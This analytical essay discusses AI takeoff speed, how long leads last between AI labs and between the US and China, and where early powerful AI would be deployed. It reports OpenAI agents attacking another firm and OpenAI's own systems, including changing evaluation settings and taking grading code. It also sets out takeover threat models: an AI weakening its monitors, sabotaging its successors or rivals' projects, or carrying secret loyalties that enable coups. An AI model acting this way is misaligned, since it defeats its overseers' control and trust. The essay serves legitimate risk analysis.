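Kokotajlo argued that economic output is a bad way to date a takeoff. In his view, the date that matters is the point of no return for people who want to reduce the risk. Economic growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities, but they may require different abilities and follow them after different delays, so it would be a coincidence if they arrived together.

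He gave several reasons why the point of no return might come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay that much for a brilliant strategist. Faster growth requires new products, robots and factories, and building them can take longer than a political or military takeover. Rival states might also hoard their best AI instead of selling it. And an AI with bad goals might only have to persuade officials to keep ignoring the people who warn about it.

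Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700, before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. One reader answered that growth in the leading countries was already unusual. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year from 1500 to 1700, when the world's rate was about half that. Kokotajlo agreed that this weakened his example. The exchange is a reason to watch the places where change would begin, which are now the AI companies. Carollo and colleagues report that companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

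Kokotajlo preferred to call a takeoff slow if people get warnings before the point of no return, many are alarmed, the important AI systems differ from one another, several projects are near the front, and the world has already become strange. In one of his scenarios, companies need years to deploy AI widely, so economic growth stays at 3 percent while everyone becomes alarmed at how fast AI is improving. Research then takes off, and growth jumps to 300 percent with no period of 30 percent growth in between. This takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test but slow by Kokotajlo's.

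The end of 2026 looks much like the first half of that scenario. The attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents in July was the kind of warning he had in mind, and it had no visible effect on economic output. I find his argument less persuasive as a defense of Christiano than as a reason to ask separately whether AI has changed the economy and whether it has given people time to prepare.

### Do the old categories still fit?

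Christiano predicted that the strongest AI would arrive in a world already going crazy. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant saw no such world and no discernible effect of AI on output. The participant concluded that anyone who thought takeoff had begun, or was only a few years away, should expect the kind that Christiano calls fast. The participant did not believe that takeoff had begun or was that close.

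Another participant replied that AI's abilities had turned out to be more uneven than anyone had assumed. People used to count takeoff as starting when AI reached human level. But the programs that arrived first fall short of that level overall, while doing things that most people once thought would require it. These programs were already making programmers and mathematicians more productive, so takeoff had in some sense begun, under conditions the old models of takeoff did not describe.

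The reply is right that human level is no longer a useful starting point. But it doesn't answer the argument, because Christiano's test depends on what happens to the economy, not on human level. Uneven abilities may even make a sudden takeoff more likely. If AI is best at programming and mathematics, it can speed up AI research long before it is much use in a hospital or a factory.

### Davidson's forecast

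Davidson's 2023 model allowed for this. He expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. He gave separate probabilities for how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the mental work to AI that could do all of it.

| Time from 20% to 100% | Mental work in the whole economy | Work in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 10% | not given |
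| Less than 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 70% |

If Anthropic's 26 percent is a fair substitute for his measure, AI passed 20 percent of research there around mid-2026. By his numbers, the chance of full automation was then 10 percent by mid-2027 and 30 percent by mid-2029. Todd's extrapolation to the end of 2027 would therefore be a fast outcome, but not an extraordinary one. The substitution is generous because Claude leads that work under supervision and the figure covers only one company.

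Davidson also guessed that by the time AI could do 20 percent of the economy's mental work, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8. He thought such AI could readily add about $10 trillion a year to world output. METR's central estimates imply a speedup of about 1.7 from AI alone (2 divided by 1.2). By that measure, research has sped up about as much as he expected at that stage, but there is little sign in the economy that AI has reached it.

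His model is consistent with this difference because it concerns what AI could do, and he expected companies to take about ten years to put well-aligned AI to work throughout the economy. But he gave only a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year when it first became able to disempower humanity. That probability now looks too low. Furman's $200 billion figure covers only the United States and comes from construction and share prices, so comparing it with the $3 trillion is crude. Even if that contribution tripled every year, it would take about two and a half years to reach $3 trillion, well past Todd's date for nearly full automation.

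### What would favor each view

Several years of rising productivity growth, with people still essential to AI research, would be evidence for a gradual takeoff. The evidence would be strong if American growth reached 5 percent and then 10 percent, or if most companies heavily used AI that met Epoch's standard for employees. AI research could also reach about twice its old pace and then stop accelerating, perhaps because experiments need more computing power than anyone has. The rest of the economy would then have time to adopt the AI that already exists.

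A sudden takeoff would become more likely if Claude's share of research passed 50 and then 90 percent while productivity hardly moved. A growing gap between the models companies sell and the ones they keep for themselves would be another sign. Mowshowitz points out that the recent acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, so the public may see the change late. Companies might also shift computing power from customers to their own research, which would speed up AI progress while holding back its effect on output.

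If AI did nearly all the research and progress still did not accelerate, the economists who stress weak links would have the better case. If output stayed flat while AI caused more serious incidents and governments took control of laboratories, Kokotajlo's way of measuring takeoff would look better than Christiano's.

Outsiders can follow only some of these signs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that even the abilities of public models are getting harder to measure. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, almost all public knowledge of automated research comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Anthropic has started to publish how it divides its computing power and plans to let several outside organizations check its figures. If other companies did the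 same, outsiders could see a shift of computing power away from customers months before it appeared in any statistic on output.

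## How long are the leads, and what shortens them?

At the end of 2026, the leading American AI developers are usually within about three months of one another, and the best Chinese models are roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones. These figures cover only models that outsiders can use. AI can now improve a lot in a few months, so even leads of this length can mean a large difference in what the models can do.

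### Turning scores into months

There are several ways to convert a gap in benchmark scores into a length of time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) studies models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He starts from the day a model's weights became public and looks back to the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high.

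| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (United States) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (United States) | 175 |

After a release, a follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. If a developer releases a model every four months and each is 64 days behind on arrival, the developer will seem 64 to 184 days behind, depending on when somebody checks.

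Another method is to divide the gap in scores by the usual pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open models have on average been 8 points behind the best closed ones on this index, or about four months, which implies progress of about 2 points a month. On September 1 the gap was 5 points, or about two and a half months. This method works even when the follower hasn't yet matched any of the leader's recent models, but it assumes that progress is steady.

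Mozilla also estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on how long a task AI can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models this length has doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means a ratio of

2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

If the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open model can manage tasks of about 7 hours. The length of the tasks open models can manage has doubled every 3.9 months. If the trends for open and closed models both continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

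That kind of extrapolation has a poor record. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would reach zero on December 3. On that day, Raschka's measure, which uses a related index from the same company, showed a gap of three months. Dborin had not taken the forecast very seriously, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. Much of the apparent catching up had come from coding.

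A fixed set of benchmarks also can't fairly compare models released several years apart. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark reflects the time when it was made. They also say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas newer Chinese models can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. Yet by Raschka's measure, R1 was only about a month further behind at its release than Kimi K3 was at its own.

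### The three gaps

The gaps between American developers are the smallest. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported scores of 169 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At 2 points a month, Google was about six weeks behind. Release dates give a similar gap, since Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which Raschka dates to the beginning of September, six weeks before Argon's public release.

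On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was 5 points above the previous record, or about two and a half months of average progress. The lead in calendar time can't be measured until another company matches the score. Small differences on the index mean little. Epoch gives Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, although they had the same score in October, and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

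The best open-weight models are currently Chinese, so the gap between closed and open models is largely the same as the gap between the United States and China. By Raschka's figures for December 3, China was about three months behind the American leader, while the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

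Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives longer estimates. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has a stake in the subject, but he also knows about models that outsiders have not seen.

Leads given as percentages are harder to interpret, because the number of months they represent depends on how quickly scores were rising. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 8 percent below Fable 5.2 and three months behind.

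### What unreleased models do to the estimate

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The correction is simple if one knows how long each side held its model back:

real lag = measured lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose a follower seems three months behind, judging by release dates. If the leader kept its model internal for three months before release and the follower did so for one, the real lag is five months. If both hold their models back equally long, the measured lag is correct.

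The measured length of a lead can depend on which release date is used. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, about four weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public. Argon's own public release came on October 13, about six weeks after Fable 5.1's. The public doesn't know when each company's own researchers started using these models, and those dates matter more in a race to automate research.

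Developers of open-weight models have less reason to delay a release, since much of their influence comes from releasing good models early. If they release sooner, figures based on public releases understate the American lead. But Chinese companies may also have better models they have not released, so it is hard to say how much the figures understate it.

### How much ability fits into three months

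ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

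A follower eight months behind would have scored almost nothing. For a shorter lag, the follower's score depends on how scores rose between the two results. If they rose in a straight line, a follower three months behind the 70.3 percent result would have scored about 44 percent. If they followed an S-shaped curve that began at 1 percent, it would have scored about 23 percent, roughly a third of the leader's score.

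One benchmark is a weak basis for judging strategic power. Adapting the setup added 30 points, slightly more than the straight line rises in three months, so part of an apparent lead in models may be a lead in the software around them. The score also can't exceed 100 percent, so a follower that reaches 100 seems to have caught up even if the leader has since become much better at harder things. Although GPT-6.2 Astra can now master unfamiliar games, it was one of the six models that fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee when Hong tested them in November.

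A government worried about a rival would care more about the gap in cyberattacks, weapons design or AI research than about the gap in games. Of those three areas, cybersecurity is the only one where outsiders can currently measure the gap well, and the gap there is about twice as long as the general one.

### What shortens a lead

Publication is one way discoveries spread. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. Followers don't have to rediscover a published idea, but they still have to make it work. In Epoch's research test, two models that had probably read about a new training method still could not fully match it.

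Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies now compete for the lead. One experienced researcher can save a new employer months of failed experiments, but this would be hard to measure, and nobody seems to have a good estimate.

A follower can also collect a better model's answers to a large number of questions and train its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 showed how well this works, using R1 as the teacher. A smaller model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect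 over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Training on a leader's answers brings a follower closer to the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead.

Theft can remove a lead in a day. Whoever copies a model's weights has the model without having to train it. In 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. But the thief may not learn how to build the next model, and still needs enough chips to run the stolen one at scale.

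Open weights have the same effect without anyone committing a crime. Anyone with enough computing power can have a model about three months behind the best, even in a country with no AI developer of its own. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out how to attack the flaws by studying published security fixes that had not yet reached users. This previously required considerable expertise or special access to a leading closed model. But none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined included the full recipe for the training data, so users still depend on the developer for the next version.

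When a developer sells access to a model, customers can use it as soon as it comes out, and they have no lag as long as the developer keeps selling. Selling access also gives rivals outputs to train on. Prices fall so quickly that few customers have to wait long to afford a model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent every three months, or 13-fold a year. By the time a follower matches a three-month-old model, that level of performance costs roughly half as much.

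Sales can also lengthen a lead, because they pay for chips and staff, as Christiano argued. Stewart gives annualized revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, compared with about $11 billion for six leading Chinese companies combined.

### What lengthens a lead

A company that withholds a model prevents rivals from studying it or getting its outputs, while its own researchers can still use it, but the company loses revenue. Good security protects a lead in a similar way, but it also slows the leader's own staff, and it can't stop followers from using discoveries the company publishes or making discoveries themselves.

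Computing power is the largest American advantage. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. New capacity has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If China's total grew at that rate, it would take

log(7.2) / log(2.5) = 2.2 years

to reach the present American total. The United States is therefore about two years ahead in chips, but only three to seven months ahead in models. Something must be closing most of the difference. Chinese companies can copy or borrow many American discoveries, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks they also use their chips more efficiently. Location is an imperfect measure, too, since Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad.

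Stewart cites an estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million copies of a leading model at once. If countries kept receiving the same shares of chips, American data centers could run 22 million to 122 million copies and Chinese ones 3 million to 17 million. Not all copies would do research, and experiments also need chips, but the side with more chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments.

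Since 2022 the United States has tried to preserve this advantage with export controls, which restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Some restricted chips still reach China. Between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Stewart, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all smuggled AI servers, at $80,000 to $150,000 each, that would be about 21,000 to 40,000 machines. The mismatch fits smuggling cases that have led to criminal charges, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

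It is difficult to say how many months the controls add to the American lead, because nobody can observe the Chinese models that would exist without them, and a shortage of chips may have pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient. The lead is two years in chips but a few months in models, which suggests that the controls have held back Chinese hardware much more than Chinese AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to keep the controls, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills on chips that Amodei supports.

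Automated research could change the length of leads most. Suppose one company is three months ahead and its AI doubles the pace of its research, while its rival continues at the old pace. After six months the leader has made a year's worth of progress, and the rival needs nine more months to reach the leader's position. But if the rival gets equally good AI three months after the leader, it stays three months behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. So automation lengthens a lead measured in time only if the follower can't automate in the same way. Fable 5.2's record score was higher than the earlier trend predicted, which is consistent with Anthropic beginning to extend its lead, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is just one data point.

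### What happens when a leader waits

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

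The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought it would barely delay the arrival of dangerous AI. The group's model gives a median delay of two to three days, though Lifland and colleagues think the true delay is slightly longer (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Their main assumption is that other research continues. Staff can go on testing new methods with the best model they already have, and when the training run starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned. The company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it during those six weeks. If the new model makes research faster by a fraction g, a delay of 42 days sets the company back by

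42 × g / (1 + g) days

A 6 percent gain in speed gives a setback of 2.4 days, close to the group's result. If the new model doubled the pace of research, the setback would be 21 days. This formula is much simpler than the group's model, but it shows why a six-week delay can cause such a small setback, and why the same delay would cause a larger one later, when each new model contributes more to research.

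The assumption isn't quite right for Anthropic. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work that makes its models more capable. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also noted that this was more than a delay. Losing those people could slow research more than the late start does.

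A repeated wait has a larger effect. Anthropic will also, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait throughout the takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. This estimate generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

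*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits because the wait applies to each new AI model, but not much longer, because researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

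Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because they are measuring different things. If OpenAI and Google keep to their schedules, Anthropic could lose more than half of its two-and-a-half-month lead in released models, but its position in research might slip by only a few days. The next few releases will help show which matters more, though they can't test a forecast as precise as a two-day delay.

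### A company's lead and a country's lead

No company has kept a long lead in the recent data. Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place in October, Anthropic moved ahead in November, and Google had risen from 9 points lower to within 3 points of the top in about six weeks. Some of that jump came from Google's release schedule, since its previous model belonged to a cheaper line. But a company whose next model is late can still lose first place before it has done much with its lead.

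A country's lead is steadier than a single company's, because the United States is still ahead when OpenAI overtakes Anthropic. Developers outside the United States have to match the best of several American companies. The open-weight lags in Raschka's data have stayed between about two and six months since 2024. A government can also restrict chip exports, which no company can do to its domestic competitors.

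The American advantage in chips is also spread across companies. If three companies divided the American share equally, each would have 24 percent of the world's AI computing power, only 2.4 times as much as all of China. At present growth rates, a Chinese project that pooled the whole country's chips would be less than a year behind each company in computing power, but more than two years behind the United States as a whole. A single project could use the full American advantage only if the companies pooled their chips, either by choice or because their government forced them to.

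Amodei and Mowshowitz think the United States' lead over China is long enough to allow reasonable precautions, and a delay of six weeks or even 90 days seems compatible with estimates of that lead. But Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the lead, and therefore wants an agreement with China.

Neither kind of lead is close to decisive at the present pace. Kokotajlo's threshold was 30 years of ordinary progress. At the doubled pace METR estimates for Anthropic, a three-month lead equals six months of ordinary progress, and a seven-month lead equals 14 months.

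## Where will the first highly capable systems sit, and who will use them first?

The first highly capable system will almost certainly start on computers that its developer owns or rents, as new AI models do. How much it can do outside the developer depends on what people have already handed over to weaker AI. In a gradual takeoff, older models may already be acting for companies, ministries and armed forces, and the new one could take over their work as soon as it is released. In a sudden takeoff, the developer may be the only important institution it can act in.

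### How a better model can gain power that nobody grants it

An organization that lets AI act, not just advise, can often work faster and more cheaply than its competitors, so competition pushes organizations to delegate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists this pressure as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk, because it could drive people to deploy AI in unsafe ways even though nobody benefits. To do delegated work, an AI needs permissions, such as a login, a budget or the right to change a database. Organizations usually attach these to the job and not to a particular model, so when a better model takes over the job, it gets all the old model's permissions.

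Its influence can then grow without anyone deciding to give it more. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $10,000 per order without asking. If a new model lets it handle 200 orders a day instead of five, the most it can spend in a day rises from $50,000 to $2 million under the same limit. A manager with time to check 20 orders a day, who used to see every order, now sees one in ten.

Something like this replacement has already happened with a model that has unusually strong hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company deployed Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software, as an upgrade to an earlier preview. Participants got a stronger model for work they were already doing.

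Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, made much of this argument years before ChatGPT, in the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) pointed out that developers might release an AI on purpose, or even put it in charge of a large company, whereas the usual story had it escaping from developers who wanted to contain it. Developers might release it for profit, because they were confident it was safe, or because they thought confining it was wrong. Criminals might also release one, as might someone close to death with little to lose.

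Sotala's chapter also describes how upgrading an AI can transfer control to it. If an upgraded AI takes over work that people used to do, it becomes more capable and fewer people are left to watch it.

An AI could end up in control while officially giving only advice. If its advice has never been wrong, people will be reluctant to risk their jobs by rejecting it. Sotala (2016) adds in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that following an AI's recommendations is an excellent way for an official to avoid blame.

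Such deference can be sensible. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 990 of them good. A manager rejects eight of the ten bad ones but also mistakenly rejects 5 percent of the good ones, so about 50 of the manager's 58 or so rejections are mistakes. If 999 of the next model's 1,000 recommendations are good, a manager who errs at the same rates will reject about 60 good ones for every bad one. The manager will probably then stop objecting, and the one bad recommendation will go through. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google takes increasingly questionable actions on the advice of a strategic AI adviser like this, while code the adviser wrote secretly sabotages other people's AI projects.

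Businesses take on large risks of this sort when the profit is high enough. Sotala's example is Knight Capital, a trading company that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software fault. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers, and that a setting meant for the new software had activated old, unused code on the eighth. Nobody had decided to let the old code trade that day, but it still had access to the stock market and sent millions of orders in 45 minutes.

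The argument has two weak points. First, organizations can review permissions whenever they change models, and some have to. American bank regulators, for example, told banks in 2011 guidance to validate material changes to their models. Second, AI is not yet deeply embedded, because most companies use it little or not at all. If a takeoff began within a year or two, the decisive system might inherit many permissions in programming but very few in places like hospitals or courts.

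### Inside the developer

A highly capable system used inside the company that built it could influence the design of its successors. It might weaken the software that monitors it, leave a flaw in the next model's training, or help somebody copy the weights. The OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July also targeted OpenAI's own systems. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

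Employees are best placed to notice such things, and outsiders mostly depend on what the company tells them. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball, 2026). He says this to explain why companies should accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access as employees.

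Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so a company that gets into trouble can stop cooperating when oversight is most needed.

Switching the system off should be easiest here, since the company controls the computers and no customers depend on an unreleased model. But the company would have to notice the problem in time and be willing to fall behind its competitors. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the internal use of a dangerous model as well as its sale. Lifland agrees, but expects disputes over judgment calls because nobody can yet assess these risks very well.

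### In the armed forces and intelligence services

A military system would probably take part in fewer decisions, but more of them would be about life and death. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini, to about three million people. Most of these people would use it for tasks such as research and drafting documents rather than controlling weapons.

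The need for speed pushes armed forces to give machines more autonomy. The operators of some missile defense systems have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which Sotala thinks may be too little time for a meaningful decision. His later chapter gives three more reasons for autonomy, taken from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Enemies can jam the communications links that remotely piloted drones need, air combat is already testing the limits of human reflexes, and drone operators are expensive and their boredom causes accidents.

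People can also lose control of a weapon while still holding it. Sotala describes a robot that locates snipers and points them out to soldiers. Once the soldiers trust the robot, they are in effect carrying out its orders, and arming it would only remove a formality.

Secrecy leaves fewer people able to notice problems. The supplier may not be able to see how officers use its model on a classified network, and legislators may learn of that use long afterward. Commanders can order a shutdown, but that would be hardest during a crisis, when they rely on the system most.

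A supplier can refuse to take part, but its refusal has limited effect. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and within a day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department, which OpenAI said contained similar limits. A state with several suppliers is better protected against a fault in one model, and it can also more easily ignore any one company's refusal.

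### Across the economy

Personal agents give AI systems permission to act for a very large number of people. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. On December 2 OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

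None of these permissions matters much on its own. But if 10 million agents could each spend $100 a week without asking, together they could spend $1 billion a week. They could also send 10 million emails in the names of people the recipients trust.

Far more people could notice trouble here than in a laboratory or an army. Users check their bank statements, banks look for fraud and journalists investigate complaints. But each user or bank sees only a small part of what the agents do, and perhaps only the developer can see a pattern across all the agents.

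Any user can disconnect an agent, and the developer can stop all its agents at once, or be forced to by a government. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their launch. Hardly anybody can have depended on them by then. If businesses had run their payrolls and deliveries on them for three years, the same order would have done enormous damage, and officials might not have dared to give it.

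Some agents might have no user to disconnect them. Sotala's chapter cites a legal argument that a person in the United States can register a company, sign an agreement that the company will do whatever an AI decides, and then withdraw, leaving the AI to run a company with no human members. A court could still freeze the company's bank account if somebody noticed and complained.

A developer, approved defenders and the public can all use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which only approved organizations can use, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. If that model had a hidden fault, all three groups could have the fault at once.

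### People who get access first

Early access can give some people power over others even if the AI is perfectly obedient. In April 2026 Anthropic sent a preview of Mythos to about 150 organizations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and, in collaboration with the US government, gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described trusted access programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Organizations in those fields can now apply for Mythos 5.2.

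The organizations that received the preview in April could use a model of this class about two months before the public. If the length of the tasks that the best models can do doubles every 5.5 months, as in METR's data, it grows by a factor of 1.29 in two months. If progress became ten times as fast, it would grow by a factor of about 12 in the same time.

The other advantage, having fewer safeguards, remains after the public gets the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent requests on some dangerous topics to a weaker model, and did so in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos users had some of these safeguards lifted, so an ordinary user can have the same model as a government contractor but be unable to use it for the same things.

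The US government wants early access. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order provides a basis for workable regulation but that the framework should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, worries that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

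Events soon supported Heath. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a directive to halt foreigners' use of the models. Anthropic withdrew both until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. By October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

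The 30 days also count back from a model's release, so if a company uses a new model internally for 90 days before releasing it, the government need not see it until day 60. If the company "goes quiet", as in Kokotajlo's scenario published by AI Impacts, and never releases the model, the 30 days never begin.

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, which slightly limits its own early access. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees this experiment as a first step toward a speed limit on self-improvement. In the example with a 90-day delay, Anthropic's researchers could start using the model for this work on day 14, but the government would not have to see it until day 60.

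The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the promise of a 14-day wait extremely weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Six waits would then add up to 84 days at most. He is right that this is short compared with the years that Lifland thinks safety would take. But if the company lets safety staff and embedded evaluators use each model fully during the wait, they do get two weeks to find problems before it helps to build its successor.

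### Taking over a state from within

A company with exclusive access to the best AI would still have no army, but it could get one by gaining control of a state. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the American government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery", usually after AIs it built or bought have taken over the company.

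This helps Kokotajlo's case against Christiano, who accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war but doubted that a company could. If a company can first capture a major power, the difference between the two matters much less. However, an AI that writes persuasive messages and finds politicians' weak points would give its owner a large advantage only while opposing parties, newspapers and companies had nothing similar.

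*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how people could seize power by force or fraud. A leader who wants to overthrow a constitution normally needs many others to cooperate, and they can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building. Commanders later testified that he had ordered the lawmakers dragged out, but the troops did not do it. The lawmakers voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after it began.

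The three researchers identify three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the head of state. Someone who helps train the AI could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the systems it helps build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

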